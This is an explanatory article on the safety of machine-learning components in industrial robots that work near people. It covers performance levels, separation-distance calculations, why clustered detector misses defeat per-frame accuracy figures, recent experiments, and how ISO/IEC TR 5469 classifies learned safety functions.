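# Safety of machine-learning components in industrial robots that work near people

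## How robots are made safe around people, and what learning changes

Industrial robots are automatically controlled, reprogrammable arms that move along three or more axes. Factories and warehouses use them to weld, paint, assemble and stack goods in areas closed to the public. For most of the robots' history, engineers programmed each movement in advance. Robot makers now also fit components trained on data, such as a network that detects people in camera images or a model that works out how to grip an unfamiliar carton. Some of these components keep changing after the machine is sold. Machine safety practice developed around parts whose behavior stays the same after testing, and engineers are still working out how to handle parts whose behavior changes.

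The first such arm, the Unimate, dates back to a patent that the American engineer George Devol filed in 1954. It was shown to the public in 1961 and installed in a General Motors die-casting plant, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American standards institute, ANSI. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes three early deaths. In 1979 an automated transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died after jumping over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. In 1984 an American die-casting operator died after he bypassed an interlocked gate and crossed the safety rail to clear scrap from the floor.

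### From the fence to the safety function

A fenced robot runs a fixed program that moves the arm along the same path in every cycle. The fence, or another kind of guard, keeps people out of reach, and an interlock on the gate cuts the power when somebody opens it. As long as the guard and interlock work, nobody is within reach of the moving arm, so mistakes in the program hardly affect anyone's safety unless they cause the arm to throw something.

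Fences take up floor space, and they get in the way when a production line changes often or when a person and a robot share a job. Without a fence, people must be protected by safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A typical example is the protective stop, which automatically halts hazardous motion. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes these functions reliable enough for the risk they control.

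Two safety functions provide most of the protection that a fence would. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people near the robot, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before anyone can touch it. A standard formula gives the minimum distance based on walking speed, reaction time and braking time. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits by limiting the arm's speed or changing its posture.

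A contact limit caps the force a robot may exert on a person, for example when its arm pins a worker's hand against a stack of cartons. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, required the force to stay below the point at which pain begins, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The permitted force depends on whether the contact is a pinch, where the pressure builds slowly and stays, or an impact, where it peaks and falls away. It also depends on whether the surface is blunt or fairly sharp, and truly sharp shapes are not allowed on the robot's surface at all.

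Such limits rest on experiments with volunteers. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum against the thighs and upper arms of 37 young men, starting at 0.8 metres per second and increasing the speed by 0.1 until each man reported pain. A wedge typically hurt at lower forces than a cylinder, and Han and colleagues doubt that one limit per body part can suit robots of every shape. They did not test the hand, because its bones might break, or women, because too few applied. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain begins below the values in ISO/TS 15066, but that even at the maximum pain volunteers would bear, only a very few had minor bruises. Part of the gap may arise because researchers conventionally set the limit at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, where three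 in four volunteers already feel pain. A robot that keeps to its contact limits may therefore still hurt people, though this evidence suggests it is unlikely to injure them seriously.

### What a performance level measures

Designers begin with a risk assessment. They list the hazards (potential sources of harm, here mostly crushing and impact) and estimate for each how bad an injury would be, how often people come within reach, and whether a person could get out of the way. They then reduce the risk in a fixed order: they first design the hazard out, then add safeguards, and only then use instructions and warnings. The same order appears in ISO 13849-1, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for safety-related control systems (ISO, 2023). Where a safeguard depends on the control system, the designer gives it a required performance level (PL), from a (least demanding)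 to e (most demanding).

In an unfenced palletising cell, for example, an arm stacks cartons from a conveyor onto pallets, and a worker walks in many times a shift to fetch full pallets and pick up fallen cartons. The arm could break bones or cause worse injuries, and the worker is exposed to it often but can usually step back if it moves at moderate speed. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives performance level (PL) d for this combination of severity, exposure and chance of avoidance. If the worker had almost no chance of avoiding the arm, it would give PL e. ISO concedes that these estimates will vary because the criteria are subjective.

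Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists PL d as a probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, on a scale that runs from PL a, at up to 10⁻⁴, to PL e, at down to 10⁻⁸. IEC 62061, the parallel standard for machinery, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), a scale from the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. Robot designers treat SIL 2 as the counterpart of PL d. At the upper limit of PL d, a safety function fails dangerously about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. A company that runs a thousand cells with such a safety function continuously should then expect nearly nine dangerous failures a year, or about one at the lower limit. A dangerous failure can injure someone only if they are in the way while the safety function is out of action.

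Engineers calculate this number by splitting the safety function into a sensor, some logic and the relays that remove power. They go through lists of the faults each part can develop and estimate its mean time to dangerous failure. They give credit for a second channel that can stop the robot if the first fails, and for self-tests that find a fault before the safety function is needed. They also have to allow for causes, such as heat or a power surge, that could disable both channels at once.

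All of this assumes that the engineers know how the parts can fail. It suits random hardware faults best, such as a relay contact that welds shut, because these occur at a roughly steady rate. One way to do the calculation is with a Markov model, in which the system moves between working and failed states at constant rates. Users of ISO/DTR 13849-3, ISO's draft report on such calculations, must check that this assumption fits their own system. Design mistakes, including software bugs, have no such rate. ISO 13849-1 deals with these "systematic" failures separately, through rules for how people specify, write and check the software. The approach also needs a fixed specification, so that somebody can tell whether the function worked. "Stop the arm when the gate opens" is a good one because a tester can open the gate and see whether the arm stops.

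### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 applies this framework to robots. Part 1 covers the arm as its manufacturer ships it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025. The new Part 1 (ISO, 2025) adds cybersecurity requirements and splits robots into two classes, with a test for the maximum force that a Class I arm can exert. Class I is for arms too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

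The new editions also incorporated ISO/TS 15066. Most of it went into Part 2, where ISO (2025) put the separation distance in a normative annex, which binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which is not binding. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from both parts because, in its view, only an application can be collaborative. That seems right, since even a light arm with padded joints can injure someone if its gripper holds a knife.

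For functional safety, the 2011 editions set one general requirement, PL d with a structure that tolerates a single fault (category 3). IBF Solutions says a list of safety functions, each with a default level, has replaced it. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the list informative, but ISO's own table of contents marks Part 2's annex on safety function performance as normative, which gives the defaults more force. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), the 2024 draft also let designers omit the category 3 structure if the probability of dangerous failure was below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at SIL 2. Designers who omit that structure rely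 more on the calculated probability. KEBA's product manager wondered whether single-channel safety would follow.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), a robot that conforms to these editions has been presumed since 7 September 2026 to comply with the parts of the EU Machinery Directive that they cover. The Directive and the list of standards that give this presumption both lapse on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces them. The Regulation uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it.

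### Where a learned component sits, and how it changes

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sorts robot control methods into five levels. The lowest is fixed trajectories, and the second is programs that adjust a few parameters to sensor readings. The third is models trained for one problem on one machine. The fourth is foundation models, which have broad pretraining and need little engineering to adapt to new tasks. The highest is a generalist that can take on a new job from instructions or a demonstration. Kube and colleagues rated 324 foundation models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model whose ratings they validated against expert judgements. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, so most learned components in working cells today are probably the narrower models trained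 for one problem on one machine.

A learned component's effect on safety depends first on its role. In the palletising cell, a trained model might serve as the task controller, choosing how to grip each carton and where to set it down, while independent safety functions on their own hardware can stop the arm regardless of the model's commands. A trained network might instead provide input to a safety function by marking people in the camera image, with ordinary programmed logic calculating the distance and triggering the stop. If a network takes in images and joint speeds and directly outputs "run" or "stop", without such logic, the learned component is itself the safety function.

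How the component changes once the cell is in service also matters. A frozen model keeps the same parameters. In a batch update, the supplier replaces a frozen model with a newly trained version. With online learning, the parameters change while the machine is running.

| Role in the cell | Frozen model | Batch update | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller | The gripping model stacks cartons for years with the parameters it had at installation | The supplier retrains it on logged picks every few months and installs the new version overnight | The controller adjusts its acceleration after each carton to reduce swing |
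| Input to a safety function | The person detector keeps the parameters it had when the assessor tested it | The supplier retrains the detector on images it got wrong, and has the new version assessed before use | Not current practice |
| Safety function itself | The "run" or "stop" network keeps the parameters it had when the assessor tested it | A new version goes in after a fresh assessment | Not current practice |

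An assessor can vouch only for the parameters a safety function had on the day of the test. If the function changes its own parameters afterwards, the new version is untested.

The top row resembles the fenced robot, though not perfectly. If the safety functions hold, it should make no difference how the controller arrived at its commands, which makes it attractive to keep learned parts in this role. But whoever assessed the cell expected the arm to lift one carton at a time, never above shoulder height, and relied on stopping distances measured at a certain load. A retrained controller that has started lifting two cartons together may need more room to brake than the safety function allows for. A protective stop also doesn't help with a carton that the gripper has already released. In Part 2 of the new standard, ISO defines a robot application to include the workpieces and the task program,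 and on a natural reading a trained controller is part of that program. Replacing the controller would then change what the integrator assessed, even if the safety functions stayed the same.

### Wrong without a fault

When a programmed safety function gives a wrong output, someone can in principle trace it to a broken part or a mistake in the code. A neural network, by contrast, is trained by an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. These examples replace a written specification of what a person looks like. The trained network produces an output for any image, including images quite unlike the examples, and for those images nothing in the training ensures that the output is correct. The output can therefore be "nobody there" when somebody is, even if the camera and processor work correctly and the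 software is the same version that passed the test.

Redundancy and self-tests, the usual safeguards, do little to catch a trained network's mistakes. A second channel that runs the same network on the same image gives the same wrong answer, and a self-test of memory and processor finds no fault because the hardware is working correctly. A second network of a different design may help, but if both were trained on the same images, they may well make the same mistakes.

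Nor does the error convert easily into a failure rate per hour. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image out of a thousand and processes twenty images a second. While somebody is in view, that makes 72 misses an hour, which looks hopeless beside 10⁻⁶. But one miss lasts a twentieth of a second, and the robot is in trouble only if many come in a row. If misses were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the detector would be better than any relay ever made. Neither figure is worth much, because misses cluster. A worker in a grey coat who is kneeling behind a pallet, and whom the network misses in one image, is still kneeling there in the next. (Standards bodies have begun to write separate documents for AI with errors of this sort in mind.)

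Such clusters often come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Suppose the supplier collected its images in a bright test hall in summer, with volunteers in short sleeves walking upright. In January the warehouse has padded coats, low sun through the dock door and a new shiny wrap on the pallets. The coats would not affect a light curtain, which registers only whether something has interrupted a beam. The network may handle them too, since trained networks often work on things outside their training examples, but nobody can tell from the design which changes it will tolerate.

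Shift can also start inside the cell, for example when a camera mount slips or dust settles on a lens. A learned task controller can also cause shift through its own actions. Kube and colleagues point out that a robot's movements change its surroundings and therefore its later sensor readings, which does not happen with a model that labels a fixed set of pictures. If a poor grip leaves one carton crooked, the robot has to place the next on a crooked stack, which was rare in the training data, and it places that carton even less accurately.

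How a model is updated affects whether its test results remain valid as conditions in the warehouse change. If the model is frozen, the results still describe the same model, but the warehouse gradually moves away from the test conditions. A batch update can adapt the model to the new conditions, but the old tests were run on different parameters, and the new version may miss people whom the old one detected. Online learning follows changes in the warehouse most closely, but no version of the model stays fixed long enough for the assessor to test it.

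## A neural network that detects people near a robot

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. CBS News (2023) reported that he died of head and chest injuries. His employer, a company that installs industrial robots, had sent him to check whether this one was working properly. Early news reports, including The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), said this happened because the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking.

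The police rejected that account a day later. According to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), which carries an Associated Press report, the head of investigations said the robot had no artificial intelligence and simply put boxes on pallets. A second officer said that its sensors were meant to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man moving near it with a box in his hands, which probably set it off. If so, the sensor correctly detected a box. The police made these statements two days after the death, while they were still investigating possible defects. Nobody had shown that a learned component was involved.

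A sensor that finds boxes is part of the task controller and has no role in keeping people safe, so another component has to stop the arm when a person comes within reach. In some newer systems, that stop depends on a neural network that detects people in camera images.

### What the accident records contain

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the most careful American count. Layne, who works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each match, and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

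Layne thinks his search missed some deaths, and he may well be right. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is more than Layne found over a longer period. The census has no separate code for robots, and there is no agreed definition of a robot.

Counts of injuries are larger but hard to compare, because each source uses a different threshold for what it records. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in the US workplace safety regulator's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, only one of which led to death benefits.

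These figures cannot show whether learned components have made robots more or less dangerous. Layne had no variable for how a robot was controlled, and he judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots. Each Ohio claim has a description of only one to three sentences. The reviewers could not tell from these descriptions whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of cases, or whether it had power in a third of cases. Descriptions this sparse are unlikely to include whether a robot's person detector used machine learning.

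Official accident lists elsewhere can be just as brief. *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a list of fatal accidents from the labour bureau in Shizuoka, Japan (静岡労働局), includes the death of a temporary worker on a welding line. In June 2025 he leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment, and the robot trapped him. He died the following January. The entry gives the industry, the size of the employer and the kind of accident, but nothing about the robot's controls or sensors, so readers cannot tell whether a trained detector was in use and missed him.

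The records are more useful for showing who gets hurt. Maintenance workers are most at risk, and they reach into machines, crouch behind them and carry parts that hide half their bodies. A supplier who photographs volunteers walking past a robot will collect few images like that, so a detector trained on those photographs may be weakest at detecting maintenance workers. The established protection is to cut the power and lock it off before anyone goes in, which Layne recommends for traditional robots. A good detector does not replace that step, though it might save someone who skips it.

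### The protective separation distance

The minimum distance S for speed and separation monitoring adds up everything that can close the gap before the arm has stopped:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers towards the robot while the system reacts and the arm brakes.
- S_r is the distance the arm covers towards the person during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
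- S_s is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose a worker walks towards the palletising arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, braking uniformly. In those 0.4 seconds the worker covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking, since its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. With 0.20 metres for C and 0.10 metres for the two uncertainties together, S is 1.19 metres.

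The worker's walking accounts for more than half of this distance, so any extra delay adds substantially to it. If the detector runs at 20 frames per second and misses the worker in three frames, the delay grows by 0.15 seconds. The worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so they close another 0.39 metres in that time. A designer who wants to tolerate three missed frames has to set the distance at 1.58 metres.

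The table shows what happens if the designer leaves the distance at 1.19 metres and the detector misses the worker just after they cross the line. The calculation favours the detector, because it treats all of the 0.30 metres allowed for reach and uncertainty as spare distance.

| Frames missed in a row | Extra delay | Extra distance closed | Speed of the arm when it meets the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
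| 0 | none | none | It stops before contact |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.39 m | 0.18 m/s |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.65 m | 0.61 m/s |
| 8 | 0.40 s | 1.04 m | 1.0 m/s (braking has not begun) |

After three missed detections, the arm is moving more slowly than 250 millimetres per second, the robot standard's limit for reduced speed, but after eight it hits the worker at full speed. Software can compensate for short gaps in detection, for instance by assuming for half a second after the last detection that the person is still there, but this does not protect a worker whom the network has not yet detected.

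### From missed frames to failures per hour

Developers usually measure a detector's accuracy per frame, whereas a performance level limits dangerous failures per hour. Per-frame accuracy can be converted to an hourly failure rate if misses are assumed to be independent. For example, suppose a detector processes 20 frames per second and misses a person in 1% of them, and five misses in a row count as a dangerous failure. The probability of five misses in a row would be 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Such a run could start at any of the 72,000 frames processed in an hour, so with a person constantly in view there would be about 7 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. That is seven times the upper limit for PL d, which is 10⁻⁶.

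By the same reasoning, the designer could easily fix this by adding 0.13 metres to the separation distance. That would be enough to tolerate one more missed frame, and the rate would fall a hundredfold to 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the range for PL e, the highest grade. There is probably something wrong with a calculation in which 13 centimetres of extra distance improves safety that much.

The calculation wrongly assumes that misses are independent, but they cluster. If the miss rate is still 1% but the detector follows a miss with another in the next frame nine times out of ten, runs of misses start about 72 times an hour. About two thirds of these runs (0.9⁴) last for five frames or more. That makes about 47 dangerous gaps an hour, compared with one in about 140,000 hours if misses were independent. Even if it took six missed frames to make a gap dangerous, the rate would fall by only a tenth.

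The per-frame accuracy is 99% in both cases. It would also be 99% for a detector that found 99 out of 100 workers in every frame and never found the other one. So even a high per-frame accuracy cannot support a claim about failures per hour without evidence of how the misses are distributed.

The designer already considered how often people are exposed when deciding that the cell needs PL d. Lowering the hourly failure rate because nobody stands in front of the arm for a whole hour would largely count exposure twice.

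Counting failures per approach makes more sense than counting them per frame. A tester has people walk, crawl and step backwards towards the arm, and reach for it, and records for each approach whether the robot stopped in time. A long run of missed frames in one approach then counts as a single failure, as it would be for the person approaching.

### How many hours would support the claim

Another option is to run the detector and count its failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a dangerous failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour with this confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A single failure in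 that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

One cell would take 342 years to collect 3 million hours. A thousand cells running day and night would take about four months, which a large supplier could manage. Staged tests produce more approaches per hour but are still slow. If people approach the arm ten times an hour in normal work, 10⁻⁶ failures per hour means one failure in ten million approaches, and the tester needs 30 million approaches without a failure. At one approach every ten seconds, around the clock, that takes nine and a half years.

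Nobody runs a safety relay for 3 million hours either, because its maker can test many identical relays until they wear out. An engineer can then combine the results with those for the other parts in a known circuit to calculate a failure rate for the whole safety function. A neural network can't be assessed this way, because nobody can measure failure rates for its individual parameters and combine them into a rate for missed people. The developer must therefore either test the detector as a whole or argue for it on other grounds, such as how it was built and what it was trained on.

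Field hours also count only if the cells resemble those in which the detector will be used and the parameters stay the same throughout, so a retrained detector may have to start again from zero. Somebody must also notice the failures. If the network misses a worker who walks past while the arm is far away, nothing happens and nobody records the miss. A supplier can find such misses by running the detector in the background for some months while a conventional sensor stops the robot, and logging every case in which the two disagree. This puts nobody at extra risk, but it will not reveal people whom both miss.

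### What recent experiments tested

Some research applies neural networks to robot safety without changing the safety function itself. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how much an existing safety function would slow a robot down, so that they could better estimate how long a job will take when people keep walking past. Written formulas are a poor guide to the slowdown because integrators often use fixed zones or a simple presence signal, and the details differ from site to site.

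Faroni and colleagues simulated a box-handling cell in which a robot and an operator both moved boxes. The safety function changed the robot's speed in steps. It halted the robot when the operator was within 1.2 metres, ran it at a quarter of full speed up to 1.5 metres, and allowed full speed beyond 2.4 metres. They ran the process 1,000 times, recorded data ten times a second, and trained neural networks on 80% of the data. One network chose among the speed steps, and another output the speed as a number.

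In Faroni and colleagues' results, the second network predicted the current speed more accurately than the first, although they write that the first did consistently better. With an error of 5 centimetres in the operator's position, the second network's mean squared error was 0.0015 and the first's was 0.0022, on a scale where full speed is 1. The first network was better at predicting the speed at a later moment. Faroni and colleagues also collected 90 minutes of data from a real cell with a depth camera, where the operator pressed a button to signal each new destination. For this data, they report accurate predictions of the average slowdown over the next 14 and 19 seconds.

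These results are useful for planning, where a wrong prediction wastes some of the factory's time but the original safety function still protects people. They would be weak evidence for letting the network set the speed itself, because a mean squared error of 0.0015 could come either from small errors everywhere or from a network that is nearly always exact but outputs "full speed" instead of "halt" about once in 660 samples. At ten samples a second, such a network would make that mistake more than 50 times an hour.

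In a 2026 prototype, by contrast, the learned detector triggers the stop. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector installed on two identical low-cost computer boards, each of which processes camera images and can stop the robot. A large language model was used only during design, to extract quantities such as maximum speed and braking distance from the text of ISO 13849-1 and help turn them into a rule that engineers could check. While the robot runs, a fixed program applies this rule to the detector's output, stopping the robot if a person is in the inner zone and slowing it if they are in the next one.

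Huang and colleagues timed the system over 10,000 cycles in three scenes: one worker in plain view, one partly hidden, and a group of two or more. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average from image capture to decision, and 58 at most. They also introduced faults to time how quickly the system detected them. It detected a hung processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38, and a lost signal from the other board in 52. Detecting a faulty sensor took about 2 seconds because they had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. Restarting a board took up to 40 seconds, while the other board kept monitoring.

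These measurements cover slow computing and broken hardware, which functional safety engineers already know how to handle. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses a person, which also delays braking, yet they conclude that they have effectively eliminated the risk of late braking. At 20 frames per second, two missed frames last longer than the slowest cycle they measured. The 2-second threshold is also a concern, because the worker and arm in the palletising example would move 5.2 metres closer together in that time. The second board covers this if only one camera fails, but low sun could blind both cameras.

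Their distance rule also requires less separation than the standard formula. It multiplies the greatest closing speed by the system's reaction time, then adds one and a half times the arm's braking distance. In the palletising example, the rule gives 0.49 metres, while the standard formula gives 1.19 metres. The rule leaves almost no room for the worker to keep walking while the arm brakes, so the arm would still be moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it reached the worker. In this example, a designer would have to choose a larger margin.

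Huang and colleagues describe a practical path towards PL d, using a structure that tolerates a single fault. They do not claim full certification, although the paper's title includes "ISO-compliant". Buyers of a certified detector should therefore check what the certificate covers. A certificate for the circuit boards and the stopping logic would provide little information about the network, and one for the network should list the distances, lighting, postures and clothing for which the assessor accepted it.

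### Backing up the detector

The simplest remedy is to add a conventional sensor, such as a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Like a light curtain, a scanner needs no training examples, and it stops the robot whether the object is a person, a pallet or a dropped carton.

The network's effect on safety depends on how the designer combines it with the scanner. If either one can stop the robot, adding the network cannot make the cell less safe, provided the scanner's distances stay the same. The network may also detect someone leaning in above the scanner's beam. But many companies want a network that can tell pallets from people, because it could cancel the stops that scanners trigger for every passing pallet. If the network can cancel stops, the scanner no longer protects a worker whom the network mistakes for a pallet.

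A middle course is to have the network adjust only the robot's speed. The network lets the arm run fast when it detects nobody in the wider area, and the scanner alone stops the arm when someone comes close. This is safe only if the scanner's separation distance is set for the highest speed the network can permit. With the same brakes, an arm moving at 2.0 metres per second needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and the separation distance grows from 1.19 to 2.22 metres. The company then loses some of the floor space it hoped to save, but if the network misses a person, the worst result is a hard stop.

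Another remedy is to use two different networks. Suppose each misses one approach in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same approach once in a million. If they share even 5% of their mistakes, the figure is one in 20,000. Improving either network therefore achieves little unless it removes shared mistakes. Training them on separately collected images should reduce these mistakes, and so should giving them different kinds of input, such as color from one camera and heat or depth from another. Testers still have to measure how often both networks fail together. By the rule of three, they need 3 million approaches without a joint miss to support a rate of one in a million.

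Two detectors also produce more false stops than one. The extra stops are partly a safety problem, because workers who have to restart a robot many times a shift will look for a way to switch the detector off. In two of the three early deaths described above, the worker had got around a fence or gate.

A third approach is to monitor the input. A separate program scores each image by how much it differs from the training images, and slows or stops the robot when the score passes a threshold. This could catch low sun, a fogged lens or an unfamiliar kind of protective suit. But the threshold is hard to set. If one ordinary frame in a thousand exceeds it, there are 72 false alarms an hour. The designer can require five alarms in a row before the robot reacts, but that takes a quarter of a second, and in that time the worker and the arm move 0.65 metres closer together.

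Huang and colleagues' results give some idea of how hard it is to recognise what is unusual. They tested their framework on spotting abnormal objects in industrial scenes, and scored it by the probability that it would rank an abnormal case above a normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The framework scored 0.84, 0.75 and 0.45 on three sets of test data, the last of which is worse than guessing. Spotting odd objects on a production line is a different problem from spotting images that a person detector handles badly, but a monitor for such images would need to score far higher before anyone relied on it.

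Even a good monitor would miss some of the detector's errors, because the detector can give a wrong answer on an image that looks ordinary. If a worker kneels behind a pallet with only a shoulder showing, nearly everything in the image is familiar, including the pallet, the floor and the lighting. The detector may then report that nobody is there, and the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm.

Some simple checks don't need machine learning. An engineer can fix a patterned board to the far wall and have an ordinary program stop the robot if the pattern moves, blurs or disappears from the camera's image. This detects a slipped camera mount or a dirty lens, usually within a few frames, and a tester can confirm that it works by nudging the camera.

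## How safety standards and assurance cases treat a learned safety function

A supplier who wants to sell the person detector as a safety component has to convince an assessor, and assessors work from standards. Both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 draw on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *AI at work* (2021), a review of technical standards for AI in the workplace, found that IEC 61508 did not address the particular features of AI systems, let alone of systems that learn. A 2020 overview of trustworthy AI from ISO and IEC also gave little guidance, referring only to classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions.

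### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508's second edition, from 2010, has tables that grade techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). One of these techniques is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning software that works out for itself how to respond to a fault. The standard makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, so the advice covers the palletising cell, though a developer may still use the technique if the assessor accepts the reasons. The entry fits the person detector badly, because a detector doesn't correct faults and whoever wrote the entry probably had rule-based programs in mind.

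The most detailed guidance so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report published that January, which engineers call TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has the same text. While ISO and IEC were still drafting the report, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety standards, described it as the first document to set principles for developing and checking learned safety functions.

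According to TR 5469, IEC was reviewing the entry on AI fault correction for a future edition, along with one on "dynamic reconfiguration", which the 2010 table also advises against at SIL 2 and above. The second entry may matter more for robots, because TR 5469 gives the example of a robot that changes its own weights through individual learning, as opposed to receiving regular, managed updates. The revision has taken a long time, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (October 2025) still cites the 2010 edition.

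### Why the usual software evidence fails

Developers of ordinary safety software rely heavily on evidence from tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, having colleagues review the code, and measuring how much of the code the tests have run. An annex to TR 5469 goes through the techniques in IEC 61508 one by one. Most of them carry over to the program that runs a network, but many are hard to apply to the network's trained parameters, which determine whether it detects a kneeling worker.

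Tracing requirements is difficult from the start because nobody can write down everything that counts as a person. TR 5469 gives the example of someone in a wheelchair. Existing standards for protective sensors avoid this problem by specifying a measurement instead, requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. This suits a network that estimates distances, but is much less suited to one that decides whether a grey shape is a coat or a pallet. Even with a good requirement, a developer can't identify the parameters that fulfil it.

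This also makes it hard to fix one weakness at a time. Suppose the supplier finds that the detector misses kneeling workers and adds 500 images of them to the training data. In a conventional program, the fix would be a separate piece of code that a tester could check on its own. Retraining may change every parameter in the network, so the tester has to check everything again.

Code review also reveals only part of how a neural network works. A reviewer can read the program that does the network's arithmetic, and TR 5469 treats such libraries much like any other software. But the network's millions of parameters come from training, and reading them all would not tell the reviewer what the network does when the sun is low.

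Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run. It is useful for ordinary software because an untested branch may contain a mistake. But a typical neural network has hardly any branches, and the computer does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph of an empty floor may therefore give close to 100% coverage, even if nobody has tested the network on a picture of a person.

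A tester can still gather some evidence by measuring the longest time the network takes per image, keeping strict records of which version is installed, and testing the detector as a black box. TR 5469 relies on black-box testing, with the size of the test set determined by the target failure rate. As calculated above, a person detector at PL d needs a test set of millions of approaches.

### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

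TR 5469 offers a scheme, which it calls an example, for deciding how far existing standards can take a developer. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review entirely under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose and can explain would usually belong here.
- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
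- Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known.

A single component can contain elements of different classes. The libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The scheme also has six usage levels, which depend on what the AI does. The table gives examples from the palletising cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
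|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that detects people and triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts the stopping rule |
| B2 | A development tool where no automated decision is possible | A program that suggests postures for testers to try |
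| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A gripping model that changes how often the arm has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model on a separate computer that predicts when pallets will run out |

Developers can apply existing risk reduction concepts to Class I technology at every level, and to all three classes at Level D because safety there doesn't depend on the AI. For Class II at Levels A1 to C, they need "an appropriate set of requirements", which they assemble from existing standards and from the testing and design methods in the rest of TR 5469. The scheme has no method for Class III at those levels. A model may learn while the machine is running only at Level D. At Levels A1 to C, all learning must take place offline during development.

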